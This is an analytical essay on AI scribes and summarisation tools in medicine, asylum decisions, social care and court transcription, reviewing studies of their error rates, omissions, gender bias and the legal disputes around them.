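In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two products under more controlled conditions. They turned recordings of eleven real appointments into scripts, which a researcher and a medical resident read aloud while a scribe listened. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. Biro and colleagues suspect that a busy doctor will find omissions the hardest errors to spot, because she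 has to remember what the patient said rather than recognise a mistake on the page.

### Do human notes do better?

A fair test of an AI scribe compares its notes with a doctor's. In the largest such comparison, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, researchers from the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The Hospitalist reports that for a visit about back pain, the humans averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. The gaps were wider when there was background noise or when masks muffled the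 speech.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports the opposite result in a real outpatient clinic. Across 18 appointments, the scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The results may differ partly because the Veterans clinicians wrote their notes as part of a study, while the outpatient clinicians wrote theirs during a working day. Eighteen pairs of notes is also a small sample.

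Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9 questionnaire, in which raters score how thorough, organised and useful a note is, among other things. A note can do well on most of these questions even if it wrongly records that the patient's mother died of cancer, when it was the grandmother who had it. In the outpatient study, the scribe scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy. The raters may also disagree with one another. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two raters' PDQI-9 scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

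Palm and colleagues, most of whom worked at Suki, took recordings of 97 real appointments and had both Suki's AI and a specialist physician write a note from each. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each note flagged hallucinations in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They still preferred Suki's notes overall, by 47% to 39%.

The 20% is surprisingly high for doctors who had both the recording and the transcript. Some may have added routine phrases that nobody said, or the reviewers may have counted reasonable medical inferences as hallucinations. Either way, a reader who sees only the 31% will blame the software for errors that doctors also make.

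Doctors also make what people say sound more certain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the test of three scribes, checked 98 notes by clinicians against transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 differed from the transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of about eleven such differences in the British notes and seven in the American ones. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A standard that every clinician's note fails is very strict, so these figures can't be compared with the scribes' 31.3%. The test of the scribes didn't include any notes by clinicians, so it remains unknown whether scribes overstate certainty more often than doctors do.

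### Why published error rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also measured how much an error rate depends on the reviewer's instructions. They took 115 of the scribes' notes, for which Opus 5 had proposed 1,295 errors, and had the same model review those errors again. The first time, it was instructed to reject an error if rejection was at all defensible. The second time, it was instructed to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

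| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes from the same products have a failure rate of 28% or 97%, depending on one paragraph of instructions. Even under the strict instruction, the choice of model doubled the share of notes that failed. The lenient review had a much lower bar for counting errors. It kept all 134 that the full panel had upheld and added another 889.

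The two rates measure different things, so neither is the true one. A doctor with thirty notes to sign needs a short list of dangerous mistakes, but a patient whose credibility depends on a note would reasonably want every wrong attribution corrected, even those that don't affect her treatment. For testimony, then, the more lenient standard for what counts as an error is closer to the right one.

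The strict instruction also affects some types of error much more than others. Across the whole test, the panel upheld 32.2% of proposed errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of proposed fabrications, but only 6.1% of proposed omissions and 4.5% of proposed cases of hardening, the lowest share of any type. A dose is easy to check against the transcript, but whether "it's probably viral" justifies writing "viral infection" is a matter of judgement, and the models' instructions were to reject a proposed error if the note could be defended. The 31.3% figure therefore probably understates hardening more than any other type of error.

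This helps to explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in this test, compared with 54% to 86% in the human audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed. The results look more alike when measured as the share of notes with an omission. The panel upheld an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at the University of California, Davis.

Even a low rate of hallucinations per sentence can affect many notes, as with invented words in transcripts. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors annotated nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If the errors are independent, a note of 30 sentences has about a 36% chance of containing at least one. A vendor could therefore describe a product as 98.5% free of hallucinations when more than a third of such notes would contain one.

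The measured hallucination rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's research team whose work Fox and colleagues discuss, cut the share of notes flagged from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. A doctor may find that sensible, but even a medically sound inference can attribute to a patient something she never said. For example, she might say that she gets breathless on the stairs, and the note might record that she reports heart failure.

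### Automated judges and missing facts

Clinics produce too many notes for people to audit all of them, so developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges can spot omissions.

They needed notes with known faults. Starting from notes that they had corrected against the transcript, they removed one fact from each of 298 and added or altered something in another 202. They then gave a judge both versions of a note, one at a time, and compared its scores. If $s_f$ is the score of the faulty note and $s_c$ the score of the correct one, the measure is

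$$D = P(s_f < s_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_f = s_c)$$

A judge that always scores the faulty note lower gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered text, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.50 is chance. In practice a judge is given only one version of the note, which is harder. The two judges that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also flagged 32% of the correct notes.

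The likely reason is that an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. The model can check an added sentence against the transcript, but the question "Is anything missing?" gives it no particular fact to look for. Rewording the question and asking it eight times made little difference.

Splitting the task into two steps improved the detection of omissions. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one is in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another, which did both steps in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Even the second version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both versions also miss when a fact is left out of the section where a doctor would look for it, if it appears elsewhere in the note.

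Most of these judges ran on a GPT model with its reasoning switched off, to keep them fast and cheap. Two of the designs did somewhat better on omissions with a Gemini model, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained. More expensive judges may narrow it. But a model still has to choose which of the patient's remarks to list as facts. It would surely list an allergy to penicillin, but it might leave out that she hasn't slept since her husband died, and then no check would detect the same omission in the note.

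### The patient's story and the doctor's time

Critics of AI scribes worry about omissions as well as errors. *Beyond productivity* (Seuren, Williams and Cresswell, 2026) reviewed 27 articles on how clinics use the tools. According to the University of Edinburgh, where the three work, the review found that AI summaries tend to favour clinical information over patients' stories and their experience of illness. The notes leave out gestures, facial expressions and emotion. Medical Economics adds that silences, which can be a sign of hesitation or discomfort, don't appear in the transcript, and that small talk, which often gives a doctor useful information, also disappears.

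Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* summarises a similar argument from the medical humanities, that scribes select, filter and reformulate what happened in the consultation and so shape how later readers understand the patient. For example, a woman with a bad shoulder might say, "I can't lift my grandson any more, and he's stopped asking." A note that records this as "reduced shoulder mobility" is accurate and may be all that a surgeon needs, but it leaves out what she came to tell the doctor, which is how the injury has affected her life with her grandson.

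Doctors were leaving out patients' stories long before they had software to write their notes. AI scribes may even keep more of them. Reviewers in Palm and colleagues' study rated Suki's notes as more thorough than the physicians' notes, at 4.22 against 3.80 out of 5. But a more thorough note may still leave out the grandson, and none of these studies measured how much of a patient's story each kind of note keeps.

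The evidence for the critics' view is thin. Only 13 of the 27 articles that Seuren and colleagues reviewed were empirical, and according to Medical Economics, they acknowledge that their analysis of risks relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved* seems right to treat the loss of narrative as a plausible hypothesis that researchers should test rather than an established harm of AI scribes. A good test would be to ask patients to read both kinds of note and mark what is missing.

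The evidence that AI scribes help clinicians is stronger, though the benefits are smaller than early enthusiasts suggested. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports on 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review, describes a randomised trial of 238 physicians in which two scribes each reduced the burden of work. The review also warns that results vary so much between studies that a new clinic might see no reduction in burnout.

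AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports on a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, in which those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a randomised trial in which a scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% but also made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct.

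The 263 clinicians also reported that they could give patients more attention, and a doctor who isn't typing may well ask a better question or notice that someone is close to tears. The patient could then tell more of her story, even if less of it ends up in the note.

Recording can also make patients say less. Seuren and colleagues found that people may hesitate to mention drug use, domestic violence or mental illness when they know that an AI is processing the conversation. The reviewers suggest that clinicians may need to offer to switch the AI off, which only works if they can still take notes themselves.

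## Summaries of asylum interviews and social-care conversations

In Britain, software now summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims, and many councils use similar tools for conversations between social workers and the people they support. A doctor who doubts a note can examine the patient again, but asylum officials often have little to go on except the applicant's own account and general information about the applicant's country. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on whether they believe the applicant.

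### How true sentences can mislead

A summary has to leave out most of what the speaker said. Whoever writes it chooses what to keep, puts it in order, decides how much space each part gets and rewords it. Johari (2026), writing about refugee law, contrasts summarising with searching, which finds existing passages. A language model reconstructs the testimony as new text, and its training data and instructions influence the result.

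Each of these choices can mislead a reader even if every sentence in the summary is true. In an invented interview, an official asks a woman how many times the police detained her. She answers, "Once, in March, at the station. In June they came to the house and kept me in the kitchen for maybe two hours, but they never took me anywhere, so I don't count that. One of them broke my mother's blue cup and kept saying sorry for it."

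A summary might read: "Police detained the applicant once, in March. In June, officers kept her in her kitchen for about two hours." Both sentences are true, but the summary omits her explanation of why she didn't count the June visit as a detention. Without it, an official could easily conclude that she contradicted herself.

The summary also leaves out the policeman who kept apologising for breaking a cup. That would be an odd detail to invent, so an official might give it some weight when deciding whether to believe her. If she mentions it again at an appeal, someone who has read only the summary may suspect her of embellishing her story.

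Order, emphasis and wording can do similar damage. If the summary groups events by topic, the cup might appear under "damage to property", far from the account of the visit. Three paragraphs on her journey to Britain and one line on the police would make the journey look like the main part of her claim. Writing "she claims" instead of "she says" that officers came to the house would make her account sound more doubtful.

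People who summarise interviews, like AI tools, choose what to leave out, and they sometimes choose badly. But an official who has read the whole transcript has at least seen what her summary omits.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, collects research on how language models summarise. They can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and too little to the middle. They also handle ambiguity and implied meaning poorly. Some of this research used other kinds of text, such as short stories, so it can't show how often the same problems occur with asylum interviews. The problems would matter there because a transcript can run to 50 pages or more and applicants may find it hard to talk openly about what happened to them.

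### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts. The summaries are meant to help officials get to know a case, or remember it, more quickly.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in the same two offices. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the summaries and a comparison group of 15 worked without them. In September and October, the groups had 45 and 15 members. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

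Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a review time of roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. The times were self-reported. According to the legal opinion, 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision at the end of September 2025. Saving 23 minutes on each would free about 24,000 hours of work and shorten applicants' waits.

Technical specialists read every summary before any official used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't specify what was wrong with them, so an invented arrest and a missing date would both count towards the 9%.

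Officials had mixed opinions of the remaining summaries. Of the 26 who answered a survey after the first pilot, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. To check a statement such as "police detained the applicant once", an official had to search the transcript for the right passage. Some officials said they saved little time as a result.

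### What unchanged decision quality shows

The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion were "sustained", which presumably means upheld. They didn't blame the tool for any of the decisions that weren't sustained.

This is some evidence that the summaries didn't cause a large number of obviously bad decisions. But the pilots were too small to rule out a smaller effect. The Home Office doesn't report how many decisions the reviewers checked. Suppose, generously, that they checked all 429 logged cases and upheld about 90% in each group. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would then be

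$$1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 \times \left(\frac{1}{334}+\frac{1}{95}\right)} \approx 0.07$$

So the tool could have raised the share of failed decisions by several percentage points without the reviewers being able to tell the increase from chance. The real margin was wider because they checked only a sample.

A bigger problem is that officials in the pilots received only summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the results can't show what officials do with a faulty one.

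The measure may also miss the most worrying kind of mistake. An official who never learns why the woman didn't count the June visit could write a careful, well-argued refusal based on her supposed contradiction, and a reviewer who didn't go back to the transcript might well uphold it. The legal opinion argues that the Home Office should have measured whether the summaries kept the facts that matter to the claim. That would be a much more direct test, and the specialists who removed the 9% had presumably already done something like it.

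### The rollout and the legal objections

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to a Home Office minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials, Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He didn't mention specialists approving each summary first, as they had in the pilots. If 9% of summaries were still faulty and nobody removed them, a backlog of 62,171 cases would produce about 5,600 faulty summaries.

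The rate may be lower now, because the Home Office could have improved the tool since 2024. However, Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reports that the tool uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since followed with much stronger models.

The legal opinion casts doubt on whether officials can read everything carefully and still save time. They plausibly could, since someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and an official returning to an interview she conducted weeks ago may only need a reminder. But the official who decides a claim isn't always the one who conducted the interview. An official new to the case may read the summary first, then go through the transcript looking for the contradiction she expects to find. The briefing also reports that the Home Office doesn't require officials to check the summary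 against the transcript. An official could therefore read all the evidence, as the rules require, and still not notice that the summary left out an explanation.

The opinion raises several legal objections:

- **Evidence:** English public law requires officials to consider all the relevant evidence and not to rely on important factual mistakes. A faulty summary could lead them to break either rule.
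- **Fairness:** Applicants should know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims, and should be able to see what it produces.
- **Data protection:** Personal data must be accurate, and applicants can't correct a summary they never see.
- **Protection from torture:** Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids returning people to face torture. It also requires a rigorous examination of their claims, which the lawyers think is unlikely if officials rely on unreliable summaries without proper safeguards.

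Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* reports the conclusion of Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson that aspects of the tool's use are likely to be unlawful. They wrote this as advice for a campaign group in March 2026, before the rollout, using public information. It is not a court ruling. The fairness objection seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on the tool's error rate. Even a very accurate tool will sometimes leave out something important, and the applicant is the person most likely to notice.

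According to Open Rights Group's briefing, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants that AI is summarising their interviews, or let them see or correct the summaries. Applicants or their lawyers can get the transcript and the audio recording. An applicant could therefore correct every mistake in the transcript and still lose her case partly because of a summary she doesn't know exists. The Home Office has also refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model. It says it completed an equality assessment, but the briefing reports that it hasn't published one.

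### What social workers found in their notes

Social workers also rely on people's own accounts, such as descriptions of abuse at home or of how well an elderly parent is coping. The Ada Lovelace Institute published a study of AI note-taking in social care in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, presented the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers but also with managers and technical experts. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that focuses on people's legal rights in social care, the fieldwork covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025.

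Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker found the AI had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts in someone who had "at no point" talked about suicide. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's page about AI, states that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. But in the case Bruff described, the social worker removed the warning before the note reached the council's system. The interviews can't show how many other serious errors went unnoticed.

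Other faults came from poor selection. Bruff described a document that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker wanted it to focus on the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. The remarks about pets may have been accurate, so a check for invented facts could miss the problem.

Several social workers also disliked the wording, which they found "very academic and very formal", and one described the way her tool referred to children as horrific. This is partly a matter of professional style, since social workers try to write about people in language that respects them as individuals. But formal wording can also remove testimony. If a child says "Dad shouts and I go under the bed", a note that she "experiences parental conflict" leaves out what her father does and how she responds.

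Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) report in *AI is being used in social services* that a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft documents. ChatGPT described a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". The document still mentioned the doll, but the new description made evidence of possible abuse look like evidence of good care. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection work.

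### The benefits social workers described

Most of the social workers in the British study were enthusiastic about the tools. Some said they spent half as long on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Some people told Bruff they could work normal hours for the first time in years, and the tools were particularly helpful to some neurodivergent staff. Social workers also said they could pay closer attention in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

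The tools may also improve the record. Some social workers told the researchers that the AI recorded details they would otherwise have forgotten. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that his council's records had become more detailed and accurate. He pointed out that adults who grew up in care sometimes ask to read their files, and a fuller file could tell them more about their childhoods.

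Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, which is fair when it only transcribes. But he also describes it producing a list of actions from a supervision meeting, which requires treating some parts of the conversation as more important than others.

Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, suggests that AI notes may turn out to be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. This is plausible, but councils have mostly measured how much time the tools save. One manager wanted to find out whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. To learn whether the AI records are more faithful, a council would have to compare both AI and human notes with recordings of the same conversations.

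### Telling people that AI writes the summary

Unlike the Home Office, Dumfries and Galloway gives people leaflets about its tool. But some people may be unable to consent even when they're informed. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they were unsure whether children could meaningfully agree to a recording. Others wouldn't use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia, because a recording device could distress them.

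Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, told the CELCIS webinar about an experiment with carers in England. Each read one of three descriptions of a care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool wrote the summary, but only one mentioned that a social worker checked it afterwards. Ratings fell sharply when the description mentioned no check. With a check, the tool scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. In their comments, many carers accepted the technology as long as people received clear information and could consent.

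Telling people about a recording can change what they say. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* (2026) describes a two-week trial in South Korea in which four social workers used an AI scribe on home visits to older people. Both the workers and their clients spoke differently because they expected the software to record them. This is a drawback of openness, but hiding the tool would be a poor way to avoid it, since people can't challenge a record they don't know about.

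The South Korean tool also gave citations, which the Home Office summaries lacked. It drew attention to information workers had missed, and the workers found and corrected its errors. But they also began to treat the recording and citations as an authority and to judge their own observations against them. If an old man says he is eating well and his social worker sees an empty fridge, the summary can cite his words but not the fridge. Citations make a summary much easier to check, and the Home Office should add them, but they favour what somebody says aloud over what a worker sees.

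### The same notes with the gender changed

A summary may also describe the same needs differently depending on who has them. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' real written descriptions of older people's needs from a London council. The study therefore concerns summaries of case notes rather than speech.

Rickman used a standard called counterfactual fairness. A model meets it if changing only a person's gender would leave the probability of each possible output the same:

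$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's output and $y$ is one possible value of it. $A$ is the person's gender, which the test changes from its actual value, $a$, to $a'$. $X$ is everything else about the person. Since two summaries are hard to compare directly, Rickman compared how often particular words appeared and how positive the language was.

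The experiment used 617 descriptions of 200 to 500 words each. Meta's Llama 3 produced a version of each with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else of substance changed. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence and records that wouldn't make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two from 2019.

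Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure. Gemma had the largest differences:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects how women's summaries tended to open with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where a man's would just state his needs. Women's summaries also often used "despite" to introduce a claim that the woman was coping well. One pair of summaries described the man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman, whose notes were otherwise identical, as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium,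 a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

Gemma used more negative language about men, but this could help them get care because councils allocate it according to need. The differences came mainly from what the models left out. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the models had added a term that wasn't in the original.

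One pair of summaries proves little, however striking, because models produce different text each time they run. The totals are better evidence, but some of the gaps are small. Gemma, for example, used about 5% more physical health terms for men than for women. Rickman also didn't test whether social workers would offer a woman less care after reading her summary. That seems plausible, though a visit to her home might correct the impression.

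Google responded to Rickman's study by saying that Gemma had already reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that newer models still have consistent gender biases when reasoning about clinical information, though the biases differ from one model to another. But it didn't test how models summarise care records, so it can't show whether the problem Rickman found has gone away.

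A social worker reviewing summaries one at a time would struggle to notice this kind of bias, because every sentence about the "independent" woman might be defensible and the social worker never sees what the model would have written about a man. Parker also says that persistent, low-level gender bias is harder to spot than a plain mistake. Rickman has published the code for the experiment, so a council could run the same comparison on its supplier's model before using it.

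## Depositions, court transcripts and police reports

Asylum officials and social workers mostly use testimony to find out what happened. Lawyers also use it to hold people to what they said. If a witness changes her story at trial, the other side's lawyer can read her earlier answers to the jury (called impeachment). A judge may decide a claim without a trial based on one answer in a deposition. Appeal judges, who never see the witness, learn what happened in court from the transcript.

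### What one word can do

Suppose a worker falls from a broken ladder and sues his employer. The worker's lawyer asks the site manager what she knew, and she answers, "I think Sam told me about it that morning. I didn't take it out of use."

| Transcript | How lawyers could use it |
|---|---|
| "I think Sam told me about it that morning. I didn't take it out of use." (correct) | The employer can argue that nobody knows for certain whether she had a warning. |
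| "Sam told me about it that morning. I didn't take it out of use." | The worker's lawyer can argue that the company admits it knew and did nothing. |
| "I think Sam told me about it that morning. I did take it out of use." | If she testifies at trial that she left the ladder where it was, the worker's lawyer can accuse her of changing her story. |

If the manager's "I think" is left out, the employer could lose the case before trial. American judges can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, if the parties have no real dispute about any fact that matters. The manager could sign a statement saying she was never sure about Sam, but judges often disregard a statement that contradicts the signer's own deposition.

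The change from "didn't" to "did" hurts the witness at trial, even though it makes her look careful in the transcript. When she tells the truth, the lawyer reads out the transcript, and the jury hears her contradict herself about the most important fact in the case. Software or a person can easily make this mistake because the end of "didn't" is often barely audible in fast speech.

### Who vouches for a deposition

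Depositions in American federal courts follow Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. According to the text in EDRM's *Rule 30*, an "officer", usually a court reporter, puts the witness under oath. The officer must record the testimony personally or have someone else record it in the officer's presence and direction. Rule 30(f) requires the officer to certify in writing that the witness was under oath and that the deposition accurately records what she said.

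A stenographer who takes a deposition hears the answers, takes them down and signs the certificate herself. She can also interrupt to ask whether the witness said "fifteen" or "fifty". But the rule allows audio or video recording instead, and any party may have the recording transcribed. A notary might then give the oath and start the recording, software might write the transcript, and an editor who was never in the room might correct it. The notary can honestly certify that the video is accurate, but that certification doesn't cover a transcript that software produced later.

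The Texas Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over an AI-assisted deposition transcript on 4 December 2026. Patrick Hughey had sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination, and his lawyer recorded the deposition of a company representative, Ms Redd, over Zoom. The company Skribe produced the transcript from the video using speech recognition, with help from a human transcriptionist who wasn't a certified shorthand reporter. Redd reviewed the transcript, made some corrections and certified it. Reddico never alleged that the transcript contained a mistake, but asked the trial judge to bar it because a Texas statute requires certified shorthand reporters to report depositions. The judge agreed, and also blocked three more depositions Hughey had planned to take the same way.

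The Supreme Court ruled that the judge had misread the law. Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) wrote in *In re Patrick Hughey* that lawyers may transcribe a recorded deposition by any reliable means. Anyone who objects must show that the method or the transcript is unreliable, and the judge can then order a certified reporter to transcribe the recording again. A lawyer who knowingly or recklessly uses a seriously wrong transcript risks severe penalties. The court didn't decide whether Skribe's method is reliable.

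Making the objector prove a transcript unreliable seems fair when both sides can replay the video, but an error will be fixed only if someone notices it and has a reason to complain. Each side's lawyers will check the answers that hurt their client. A bystander who testifies about a car crash may have no lawyer, and if the transcript makes her sound more certain than she was, perhaps neither side will care enough to fix it.

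### When a witness can change her answer

Rule 30(e) lets the witness review the transcript or recording, but only if she or a party asks before the deposition ends. She then has 30 days to list any changes "in form or substance" and give her reasons. The officer attaches the list to the certificate, so later readers can see both the original answer and the change. Columbia's oral historians, by contrast, leave no trace of a speaker's corrections in the final transcript.

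Courts disagree about what "substance" allows. Jankie, in *Reading, Signing, and Making Corrections to Depositions*, a paper for trial lawyers, cites a leading case on each side:

- **Podell v. Citicorp Diners Club (1997):** The federal appeals court in New York read the rule broadly. A witness may change the substance of her answers, but the original answers remain part of the record, and the other side can still use them against her.
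- **Hambleton Bros. Lumber v. Balkin Enterprises (2005):** The federal appeals court for the western states held that witnesses may use the rule to correct their testimony but not to contradict it. The judges were worried about witnesses who rewrite damaging answers to avoid losing on summary judgment.

The New York approach fits the wording of the rule better and lets a jury compare the two answers. But the western approach addresses a real problem, because a lawyer who sees that an answer has ruined the case has 30 days to help the witness replace it with a more favorable one.

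In Thorn v. Sundstrand (2000), a third federal appeals court, in Chicago, didn't allow changes that contradict the transcript unless they could plausibly be corrections of a transcription error, "such as dropping a 'not'".

This distinction matters more if software writes the first draft. When the site manager changes "did" to "didn't", she contradicts the transcript just as a coached witness would. A strict judge who trusts the transcript might reject her correction and leave her with an answer she never gave. Judges can settle the question in a minute by checking the recording, and they should do so before deciding that a witness is trying to change her testimony. In this respect she is better off than a witness whose words survive only in a stenographer's notes.

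A witness still has to find a mistake in her deposition transcript before she can correct it. Federal depositions can last seven hours, and few witnesses will listen to the whole recording. A missing "I think" is particularly easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence matches what she remembers saying. If nobody asked for a review before the deposition ended, she has no right under Rule 30(e) to correct anything.

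### Hearings that leave no record

Many American court hearings have no transcript. According to California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*, the state held 4,214,365 family, probate and larger civil hearings between April 2023 and March 2026, and about 71% of them had no verbatim record. California's courts employ 1,101 court reporters and estimate that they need another 458. From January 2023 to March 2026 they hired the equivalent of about 382 full-time reporters and lost about 366. Nearly half of the state's active licences are at least 30 years old, which means many reporters will soon retire. Hiring a private reporter for a day of trial costs about $3,300.

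Someone who loses at one of these hearings will struggle to appeal, because appeal courts presume that the trial judge was right unless the record shows a mistake. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a charity that helps survivors of abuse with appeals, told the California Supreme Court that it had turned away dozens of people because their hearings had no verbatim record. In some cases, the person's own account suggested a good appeal.

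California law restricts electronic recording in most of these cases, even when no reporter is available. On 10 August 2026 the state's Supreme Court made an exception for people who can't afford a private reporter. Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) wrote in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* that courts must give them a way to get an official verbatim record, which can be an electronic recording. Sabalow (2026) calls the decision a blow to court reporters' unions in *No court reporter?*. Dangelantonio (2026) reports in *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings* that by November, people in certain Los Angeles cases could ask for an official audio record if they couldn't afford a reporter and the court had none available.

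The ruling concerns recordings rather than AI, but an appeal usually needs a written transcript. Courts that could never hire enough stenographers may also struggle to find enough typists, and they will be tempted to use transcription software.

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), the main American professional body for stenographers, opposes replacing its members with software. *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026), published in the association's journal, the JCR, reports that the board adopted the statement on 24 February 2026. In the statement, printed in its *Policies and Procedures Manual*, the association accepts AI as a supplement but says it "cannot replace a trained, certified, impartial human court reporter". The association also commits to ensuring that the official record comes directly from the reporter's work.

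Supporters of digital reporting, in which a trained person monitors a recording and somebody transcribes it later, emphasise the shortage of court reporters. Matt Riley, who runs the American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers, calls it "a growing constitutional crisis" in California Courts Newsroom's *These States Face a Shortage of Court Reporters* (2026), which reports that the number of American court reporters has fallen by 21% in a decade. Guerrero adds that federal courts and many states already use audio recording to create the official record, and that the technology has been available for decades.

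Both associations have jobs to protect. The stenographers are right that a person in the room can clear up a mumbled answer immediately, which a recording can't do. That is a reason to hire reporters where courts can find them, but it does little for a woman whose restraining-order hearing has no reporter. Even a poor machine transcript is better for her than none if the court keeps the audio, because she can have disputed passages transcribed again.

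### How accurate the software is

Independent tests on real court recordings are scarce. *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings* (2022) tests Amazon's speech recognition on the court's hearings. The software made many errors, including in names, numbers and legal terms. The researchers adapted it using legal documents and 139 hours of accurate transcripts from the court. The work was partly commercial, so it isn't fully independent. More importantly, the court hears arguments from experienced barristers and almost never hears witnesses. A frightened teenager giving evidence in a busy criminal court would be much harder to transcribe.

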